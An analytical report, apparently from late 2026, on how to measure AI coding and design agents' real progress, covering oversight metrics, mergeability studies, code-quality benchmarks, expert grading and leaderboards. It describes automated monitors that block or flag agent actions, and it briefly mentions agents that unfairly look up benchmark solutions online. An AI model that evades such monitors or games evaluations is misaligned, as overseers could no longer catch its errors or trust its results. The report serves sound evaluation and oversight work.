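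An automated Claude reviewer now does part of Anthropic's code review, checking proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, which human engineers had missed.

Software also monitors the agents' work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those went to a person. According to Business Today, the system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people saw roughly one transcript in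 every one to two million through this route.

These monitors are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, and employees still check the work of the agents they use. But automated monitoring makes any count of human interventions harder to interpret. If software blocks a bad command before an engineer notices it, the count falls even though the agent has made the same mistake. The low rate of blocked actions doesn't show that the agents are careful, because a lax monitor would also block few actions.

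### Publication and outside checks

Anthropic has published a new measure in nearly every account of its internal work.

| Period | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February to August 2025 | User messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| August to December 2025 | Interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | Open-ended sessions that succeeded without correction | about 26% | 76% |
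| February to August 2026 | AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% | 26% |

All four measures moved in the direction that suggests better models. A company that tracks many measures can publish the ones that changed most, but it would be surprising if such selection entirely accounted for these changes, particularly since they are large. Each new measure also starts a new series that readers can't compare with the last. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that the rate at which staff correct or take over from Claude has been falling steadily for a year, including on the hardest tasks, but it doesn't extend the series that ended at 3.3. Anthropic plans to publish the newer metrics regularly, which should help if it keeps the definitions fixed and continues when the results are disappointing.

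None of these figures measures the hours people spend supervising. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would come closer. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Its proposals include records of how researchers divide their time, which special software could collect, and retrospective studies of how well oversight caught errors. Together these would cover most of the supervision burden, including the errors that people miss.

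Chan and colleagues list time records among the most feasible ways for a company to start measuring oversight, and think the retrospective studies would take the most effort. They also suggest that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments.

Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the automation index. How much the public would learn from this depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

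METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a company can withhold from publication. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to internal data on model training, results for internal models and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it warns that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

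Supervision may be easier to report on than research speed. An evaluator could publish how often the Claude judge agreed with human graders, or how many hours engineers spent reviewing agents' code, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

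## Expert judgements of code and other finished work

Session records show how people worked with an agent, but they are weaker evidence of whether the result was good. A more direct check is to ask someone whose approval the finished work would normally need whether it is usable and how long it would take to fix. Code is usually judged by whether it is mergeable, meaning that a project's maintainers would accept it without substantial further work. This depends partly on code quality, which covers how readable, well structured and easy to change the code is, but not whether it passes its tests.

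The clearest sign of an improvement that tests miss would be experts accepting a model's work more often than its predecessor's, even though both models have similar test scores.

### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib and Hypothesis, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked alone and couldn't see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

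It passed those tests in 38% of its runs. METR then checked 15 of its submissions for five kinds of failure and found that none was mergeable.

| Failure | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
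| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last four failures were about equally common whether or not the code passed the tests, though four submissions are too few to establish much. Every submission had at least three of the five failures, so a reminder to write documentation would not alone have made any of them mergeable.

METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each submission mergeable. The average was 42 minutes. The four submissions that had passed the tests averaged 26 minutes, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the other 11. Those that passed therefore needed about 22 minutes less repair work, but their 26 minutes was still a third of the time the maintainers took for an average task.

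Repair time is a promising measure of progress because it can fall even while experts still reject everything. But the estimates of it here are very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code. Both projects also have strict standards, so the same code might need less repair elsewhere.

### Whether maintainers accept more of the newer models' code

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

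To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, without saying who had written which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put that model's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. Any error in this rate shifts every model's score in the same direction, so it matters less for comparing models.

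After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The study treated all patches that failed the tests as rejected, which may be slightly harsh because OpenAI found that some tests were too strict. In a small check, the maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one of 27 issues, but METR hadn't picked those patches at random.

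None of the four passing submissions in the first study were mergeable, compared with about half in the second, but this difference may not reflect rapid progress. The tasks in the first study were much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, versus about 17 in the second. In the second study, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a failure it had found in all four passing submissions in the first.

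The second study can show a trend by itself because it covers five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), so the gap between them widened. We might expect the gap to narrow if models had been improving in ways that tests missed. The widening is uncertain, though, because it shrinks to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) if we include only the models that led the benchmark when they came out, and one of the three projects shows the opposite trend.

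The gap between the test score and the share of all patches that maintainers accept can also widen without the code getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. If the test score rises from 30% to 66%, the share of all patches they accept rises from 15% to 33%. The gap then grows from 15 points to 33, even though the passing patches are as good as before. The share of passing patches that maintainers accept is a better indicator of improvement that the tests miss.

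The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches do show some improvement. Between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, and METR found that the improvement was mostly in code quality. This is the kind of gain that Alderson thought benchmarks were missing, although on a small scale.

Models with similar test scores can also differ in how much work they leave for a reviewer. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse. METR converted both models' results into 50% time horizons:

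| Model | Time horizon if passing the tests counts as success | Time horizon if the maintainer must also accept the patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 1.3 times as long as GPT-5's when measured by the tests, but four times as long when measured by the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the maintainers' reasons for rejection also suggest a larger gap than the tests show.

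The study stops just before Opus 4.5, so it can't show whether code quality jumped in November 2025. The models also had only one attempt at each task, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, a patch that the maintainers rejected may have needed only a short comment from them to become acceptable.

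### Writing the maintainers' standards down

Asking maintainers to read every new model's patches is slow. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards once, so that software could apply them to any model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the resulting benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each task has an average of about 20 grading criteria.

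Some of the criteria are ordinary tests of whether the code works. Others check that the agent changed only what it needed to, or that the tests it wrote detect the original fault by failing on the old code. A model judge assesses readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions. If a valid solution uses different function names from the ones the tests use, another model adapts the tests. This addresses one of the main faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

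The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge code that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted share of the points, so a mergeable solution can score less than 100%.

In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sent its text, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this as a blocker, meaning a problem that must be fixed before the code is accepted. Ordinary tests would not have found it, though a reviewer could probably have got it fixed with one comment. Like METR's time horizons, the benchmark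 gives no partial credit for work that needs only a small fix.

On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 3.8%. Lu and colleagues also give results for the hardest 100 tasks and for all 150, so we can estimate scores for the easier groups if we assume that each model did best at the same reasoning setting throughout.

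| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |

Opus 4.8 scores only slightly higher than Kimi K2.6 on the easiest tasks but 3.5 times as high on the hardest. A programmer who does mostly routine work might barely notice the difference, just as Willison noticed little when he switched back from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5.

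Cognition checked the criteria more thoroughly than most benchmark developers do. The task authors tried to write bad solutions that would pass and good ones that would fail. They also wrote four solutions of different quality for each task to check that the scores distinguished them. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often the model judge agrees with the maintainers. They say that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere they use the same figure for all misclassifications, which also include false negatives.

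Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a coding agent that competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it ranks, and it benefits if customers distrust older benchmarks. It sensibly keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about a revised version of the benchmark, labels it "Not enough info".

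### Code that the agent has to extend later

Maintainers care about code quality largely because someone will have to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents by making them build on their own earlier code. Its 36 programming problems each have three to eight stages. The agent writes a program in the first stage and must add features in each later one, keeping the code but not the earlier conversation.

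In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool only has to handle Python at first, but the second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program will have to rewrite a lot of it, even if its first version passed every test.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, CC, which counts the independent paths through it and is roughly one plus the number of branches. Each function f gets a mass:

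mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

For example, suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, and ten small functions, each with 25 lines and a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. An agent could add a feature in two ways that might both pass the same tests. If it adds 21 lines and five branches to the large function, that function's mass rises to 275 and erosion rises to 0.58. If it instead puts the feature in a separate function with 25 lines and a CC of 5, erosion falls to 0.47.

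None of the 15 models in the study passed every test at every stage of any problem. Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The rate at which agents passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems went on, while the cost of each stage more than doubled. Later stages may be harder, but a user who keeps extending an agent's program will probably need to give more help as it grows.

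These are the results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Stages at which all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

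From GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4, the share of stages that passed fell slightly, but erosion dropped from 0.64 to 0.51, an improvement that the tests alone would have missed. The drop is too large to plausibly be chance, even if we count all the stages of a problem as a single observation. The rise in erosion from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. A single statement about "recent models" would hide the fact that code structure got better in one company's models and not in the other's.

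Instructions made at least as much difference as new models did. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, a slightly larger improvement than the one from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5. But the share of stages that passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so some of the differences between models could come from the harnesses' built-in instructions.

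Erosion is also an imperfect measure of code quality. Orlanski and colleagues calculated it for 473 human-written projects and found an average of 0.34, half the figure for agents. But the most popular projects averaged 0.37 and the hobby projects 0.33, and the hobby projects seem unlikely to be better maintained. An agent could also lower its score by splitting a complicated function in two without making it clearer. Erosion is easy to calculate for every new model, so it is useful for spotting changes, but maintainers would have to confirm that a change made their work easier.

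### Reports, spreadsheets and other professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied expert review to a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human example without being told which was which.

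Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. The result is easier to trust because OpenAI published it even though a competitor's model came first. All of these models came out before Opus 4.5, so we can't use the results to check whether there was a jump in November 2025.

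Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional reviews the model's work, keeps it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task by hand:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × human time

The tasks in the subset took a person 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's work took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task. The researchers used the share of comparisons that the model won as its acceptance rate, which was 39% for GPT-5:

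4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 44 minutes less than doing the task without AI, a speedup of 1.12 times. To save any time, a model that fast needs an acceptance rate above 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, would have made little difference. This is one way that steady progress could feel like a sudden change, since a model becomes worth using only when its acceptance rate passes 28%.

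The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. A model's work can be good enough to use even when a human's is better. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and the rest as usable or even better than the human version. If that holds for all its losses, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable.

| Standard for keeping GPT-5's work | Acceptance rate | Expected time | Speedup |
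|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better than the human example | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| Good enough to use | about 82% | 185 minutes | 2.2 times |
| Always kept after review | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

The last row is the most that any improvement in quality could achieve while review takes 109 minutes.

The formula probably underestimates the savings in one respect, because people often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. If repairs took half as long as doing the task from scratch, GPT-5's 39% acceptance rate would give a speedup of 1.7 times. In other respects, the formula overstates the benefit. It leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, and the experts rated about 3% of the sampled losses as catastrophic. It also leaves out the time needed to write the instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to less than half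 their length, so the detail in them helped. An hour spent writing a full brief would more than cancel the 44 minutes GPT-5 saved.

### How far experts agree, and whether a model can replace them

In GDPval, two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50% if there were only two possible verdicts. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

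q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. But some disagreements are about taste and have no right answer, so more reviewers won't settle them.

Expert review also takes a lot of time. For its main results, OpenAI had experts grade nine comparisons for each model on each of the 220 tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. If the experts graded every comparison separately, that is about 2,000 hours per model, or roughly one person's working year. Creating FrontierCode's tasks took at least 6,000 hours, but Cognition can now test a new model without asking the maintainers again.

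Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. By the same reasoning as before, the model would be right about 75% of the time.

As with Anthropic's judge, steady errors would shrink the measured improvement but not erase it. If the errors are equally likely in both directions, a gain of ten points would show up as five. An expert who is right 82% of the time would shrink the same gain to about 6.5 points. The judge would need about 1.7 times as many comparisons to match the expert's precision, but each one costs so little that the extra expense would be small.

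Bias is harder to deal with. A judge might prefer a certain writing style, and a new model that wrote in that style would seem to have improved. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges favour their own output. Human experts may have similar biases. The graders in GDPval could sometimes guess which model they were reading, since OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the model judge a full substitute for them.

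Standards can also change over time. METR notes that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more of their code. Written criteria also change when their owners revise them. Epoch AI reports that version 1.1 of FrontierCode gives no points to runs that unfairly look up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. A higher score on a new version could come from the new rules, so Cognition would have to rerun older models on the new version to show a trend.

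Evaluators could detect drift in judges' standards by including the same old work in every round. If maintainers who once accepted 68% of a set of human-written patches later accepted 80% of them, they would have become more lenient, and a similar rise for AI-written patches would not be evidence of better models. Cognition could likewise regrade the four solutions written for each FrontierCode task whenever it changes its model judge.

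It is probably most practical to have the model judge grade everything and experts grade a random sample of each new model's work. Evaluators would then use the difference between the two sets of grades to correct the judge's score for that model, much as in Chen and colleagues' method for sessions without ratings. The experts could also record how many minutes of repair each piece needs, which neither GDPval's win rates nor FrontierCode's scores measure.

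## Human and automated judgements of visual design

When Alderson proposed having a panel of designers rank screenshots, two public leaderboards were already ranking models by people's votes on the web pages the models built. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark from August 2025 that was even closer to his idea. It had more than 4,000 expert judgements of 300 generated websites, though it compared app-building tools rather than models.

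### Two public leaderboards

LMArena, now called Arena, launched WebDev Arena in December 2024. A user asks for a web app, such as a simple chess game, and two anonymous models each build one. The user tries both, then votes for the better one, calls it a tie, or says both are bad. WebDev Arena collected more than 80,000 votes in its first few months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with an average win rate of 76%.

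These votes depend on both how an app looks and whether it works. About 18% of them were "both bad", often because the code wouldn't compile or needed a missing library.

Design Arena puts more weight on looks. People compare websites, images or videos from different models and pick the one they like. Its co-founder Grace Li (2025) announced it in *Launch HN* on August 12. The founders had been working on an AI game engine and found that the models' code usually worked but the results looked bad. They plan to earn money by testing new versions of companies' products, so some of the companies they rank could become their customers.

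### How votes become ratings

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s. The chance that model A beats model B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). A model's rating is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant that is the same for every model, so if A leads B by d points,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The last column below shows roughly how many direct comparisons, excluding ties, are needed for an 80% chance of detecting each lead, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

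| Lead in rating points | Share of comparisons won | Comparisons needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 54% | 1,500 |
| 50 | 57% | 380 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |

A 25-point lead can put a model several places higher on a leaderboard, but someone who tries both models a few times is unlikely to notice it.

### Whether the votes showed a jump

LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had two Google models in its top five on December 16, about a month after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The higher-ranked one was presumably Gemini 3 Pro.

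| Developer of the model | Rating, December 16 | Rating, December 29 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1518 | 1512 |
| OpenAI | 1485 | 1480 |
| Anthropic | 1484 | 1479 |
| Google | 1481 | 1471 |
| Google | 1465 | 1454 |
| Next best model | 1399 (OpenAI) | 1441 (Z.ai) |

On December 16, Google's best model led the sixth-placed model by 82 points, which corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons. Google's earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done well in the original WebDev Arena. If Google's second entry was also a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least 80 points behind by December 29. The votes are therefore consistent with a real improvement, though not one limited to Google. Anthropic's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, and the models in second to fifth place were too close to rank.

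LMArena had also changed the test days before Gemini 3 Pro came out. TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation* describes a new system, announced on November 12, in which models plan, build and debug an app in steps. A difference between ratings from before and after could therefore come from the new harness as well as the new model. Changes to the harness can have a large effect. In an earlier experiment, models' ratings rose by 13 to 89 points when Arena stopped requiring them to return their code in a fixed format, and a Gemini model gained the most.

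### Why a rating can't show that designs are good enough

Ratings only compare models with one another, so no rating would change if every model improved by the same amount. All five leading models lost 5 to 11 points in the 13 days between the two dates above, though there is no reason to think their designs had got worse. Chance or new competitors could explain changes this small.

Deng and colleagues had twelve models build web pages from written requirements. One model judge compared the pages in pairs to measure relative quality, and another scored each page out of 5 to measure absolute quality. They corrected these scores using professional designers' ratings of other pages. Kimi K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons but averaged only 3.18 out of 5.

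Kimi K3's win rate is so high partly because five of the other models were weak. If it beat those five every time, it won only about 62% of its comparisons with the other six. A second trial ran only the seven strongest models, in Claude Code. Kimi K3's win rate there was 65.9%, although its score barely changed, at 3.13.

Alderson claimed that Gemini 3 Pro had "crossed a line in terms of quality". Evaluators could test this by asking designers whether they would use a page as it is, much as METR asked maintainers whether they would merge a patch. Arena's "both bad" votes are a rough version of this test, and a steady fall in their share would be better evidence for the claim than a higher rating.

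Another option is to include pages made by people as a fixed standard, which Design Arena tried in 2025. In the discussion under *Launch HN*, Grace Li said models were still so bad at design that beating them was "trivial" for a person. If designers now preferred the models' pages half the time, that would be a clear change.

### How far people agree about design

A panel of designers would often disagree about which design is better. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, and the experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time.

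The designers agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as login pages and media players (54% to 57%). When Peng and colleagues asked about the most contested pairs, the designers often gave reasons of taste. Some wanted a calm screen with few options while others wanted more information at once, and they disagreed about dark backgrounds and decorative pictures. A program trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than a program trained on 20 times as many choices from the whole group. A company choosing a model should therefore give more weight to its own designers' votes than to a public leaderboard.

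People don't necessarily agree more when they are asked about usability instead of looks. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 17 people with a background in design compared pairs of websites, and their agreement was 0.308 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Peng and colleagues' designers scored 0.25 on the same scale. But the two websites in each of the 2026 paper's pairs came from the same model and the same prompt, so they may have differed little.

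Public votes also differ from experts' judgements. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts re-judge 100 pairs of apps from WebDev Arena. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with each other 91.3% of the time and with the original voters 77.4% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 65.0% and 53.0%. The experts were software engineers, so the result doesn't show how often designers would agree with the public.

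The engineers were much more consistent when they used a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each app, and their agreement with ties included rose to 92%. But a checklist increases agreement partly by setting what people should value, and it is easier to write one for whether a button works than for whether a page looks good.

### Model judges of visual work

Li and colleagues also tested model judges on 654 pairs. The best, GPT-4.1, matched the experts' verdicts 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a person. It relied mainly on the code. Its agreement with the experts was 69.6% when it had the code but no screenshots, and 60.6% when it had only screenshots.

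GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict in about 17% of pairs when the two apps were shown in the opposite order, and nearly all of these inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever app came second. Evaluators can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie.

Newer judges with more detailed instructions do better. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 84 tasks in Figma, the software many professional designers use. Three model judges each graded every design three times on 22 criteria. Their combined scores matched professional designers' choice of winner in 76.6% of comparisons, compared with 65.6% when the judges gave only an overall score.

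Model judges agree with designers more often than designers agree with one another, probably because the two studies used different kinds of pairs. Huang and colleagues compared models that ranged from very good to poor, while all of Peng and colleagues' screens came from two strong models. As leading models become more alike, we should expect both people and model judges to agree less about which is better.

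Model judges are much worse at noticing small flaws. Deng and colleagues damaged good web pages, for example by spoiling the spacing or typography, and had two Qwen models score the pages before and after. The overall score stayed the same for about 85% of the pages. Claude Opus 5 could tell which of two versions was damaged 91% of the time, but it correctly identified both the type and location of the flaw only 24.7% of the time. A judge like this could rank models whose designs differ greatly in quality, but it might miss the finer spacing and typography that make a page look professional.

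Automated judges do improve, though. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised chance-corrected agreement with people from 0.48 to 0.59, compared with 0.72 among experts. As with code, we would have to regrade old designs with the new judge before we could use its scores to track a trend.

### What voters reward and what companies select

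The best-looking entry can win even if it ignores the request. One commenter on Design Arena's launch described a contest for a "brutalist" website, a stark and plain style, in which the winning entry was bright magenta and yellow.

For chatbots, LMArena has a partial remedy called style control, which adds terms to the rating formula for differences in length and formatting so that a model gets less credit for answers that are merely longer or more decorated. This wouldn't work as well for web design, where style is a large part of what people are judging. Asking separate questions about style and about following the request makes more sense. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, does this by having one group of designers judge how well an image fits its description and another judge its aesthetics.

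Voters' choice of prompts could also distort the ratings. Many WebDev Arena votes were on sample prompts from its home page, and a developer could easily train a model to do well on those prompts. Removing duplicate prompts cut the number of votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking.

A larger dispute began in 2025 over LMArena's chatbot leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies had privately tested many variants of their models and published only the best result. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. LMArena denied treating anyone unfairly, saying that it tried to honour every testing request and that some companies asked for more tests than others.

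Luck alone would give a company only a modest advantage. If it entered 27 identical variants, each with a margin of error of 13 points, like the top model's on December 16, the luckiest would score about 13 points too high on average. That is far less than the 82-point gap in December, and new votes after the release would correct the error. But if the variants really differ, the company can choose the one that best suits voters' tastes, and more votes won't remove that advantage.

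Votes on single pairs also don't measure the sameness that Alderson disliked in earlier models' designs. A commenter on Design Arena said that every AI design seemed to have the same purple gradients, rounded corners and font. A voter who sees one such page may like it without knowing that the model gives everyone the same design.

The test can make models' designs look more alike. Willison pointed out in *WebDev Arena* that the test of that name was really a benchmark for a particular set of web tools, including Tailwind, which supplies ready-made styles. Its instructions also required every model to use grey boxes in place of images.

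Evaluators could test for variety by having a model design pages for ten different companies, removing the names and logos, and asking designers to match each page to its company. If the designers got only about one in ten right, the pages would be interchangeable.

### More than one attractive page

A working designer also has to follow brand guidelines, make the product easy to use and keep it consistent as it changes. Existing tests cover some of these skills better than others.

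| Quality | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Following a brand | FigmaEval supplies brand colours and typefaces | No criterion scores how faithfully the agent uses them |
| Usability | Arena's voters try working apps, and FigmaEval's judges look at still images | Neither measures how long people take to complete a task |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | Some FigmaEval criteria cover readable text | Button size, and whether a warning relies on colour alone |
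| Consistency across screens | FigmaEval's tasks have about nine screens each | Its two consistency criteria carry only 4 of the 53 points |
| Consistency across revisions | AUV-Bench has models repair a damaged page | It tests one repair, not a series of requests |

The repair test is the closest to how Alderson works, since he asks for one version after another. A model passes only if it fixes the flaws, keeps the content and doesn't spoil anything else. Claude Opus 5 passed 75.6% of the time. If each revision had the same independent chance of passing, the model would pass five in a row only about 25% of the time. A user might therefore have to keep correcting a model even if its first page looked excellent.

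### Standings in late 2026

On June 19, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1654 on Arena's web leaderboard, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had 1593 (Arena, 2026). Fable 5's rating was 142 points higher than the top rating in late December. If the scale didn't shift between those dates, people would prefer Fable 5's web pages to the December leader's about 69% of the time.

In November, Huang and colleagues published newer results based on professional designers' votes. These are seven of their eleven models:

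| Model | Comparisons won | Rating | Model judges' score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.0% | 1220 | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 1138 | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2% | 1077 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0% | 1075 | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 1001 | 78.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.8% | 981 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.4% | 701 | 68.4% |

These ratings can't be compared directly with Arena's because they use a different scale. The rankings also differ. Fable 5.1 won fewer than half of its comparisons, although Fable 5 had led Arena's leaderboard in June. Fable 5.1 faced newer competitors, and building a web page in code may take different skills from working in Figma. Gemini 3.5 Flash's low score is weak evidence about Google's best models, because Flash is the company's smaller, faster line. Most of the researchers work at SenseTime, whose own model ranked in the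 middle.

GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on layout, 87.5% to 86.6%. But Opus 5.5 scored 86.4% for how well it organised the editable file, compared with 69.9% for Astra. The designers could open these files, which may help explain why they preferred Opus 5.5. File organisation affects how much work the next revision takes, and a panel that ranked only screenshots, as Alderson suggested, would have missed this difference.

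Across all eleven models, 70% of designs had too much empty space, 68% had inconsistent data or interface logic, and 55% had overlapping elements.

The harness can matter as much as the model. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers chose which of two sets of designs they would hand to a client. When both systems used the same underlying model, the designers preferred the paper's own system to OpenAI's Codex in 70% of judgements and to another system, OpenDesign, in 82%. Those preferences correspond to leads of at least 147 and 263 points under the rating formula. Alderson made his prototypes with the canvas tool in Google's Gemini app, so some of what he credited to Gemini 3 Pro may be due to the tool.

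## Tests of reliability and of work with a supervisor

Expert reviews and design votes rate what an agent produced, but they don't measure how much help it needed. A test could measure that directly by including a supervisor. Few benchmarks do, because people are much harder to standardise than programming problems.

### Why benchmarks leave the supervisor out

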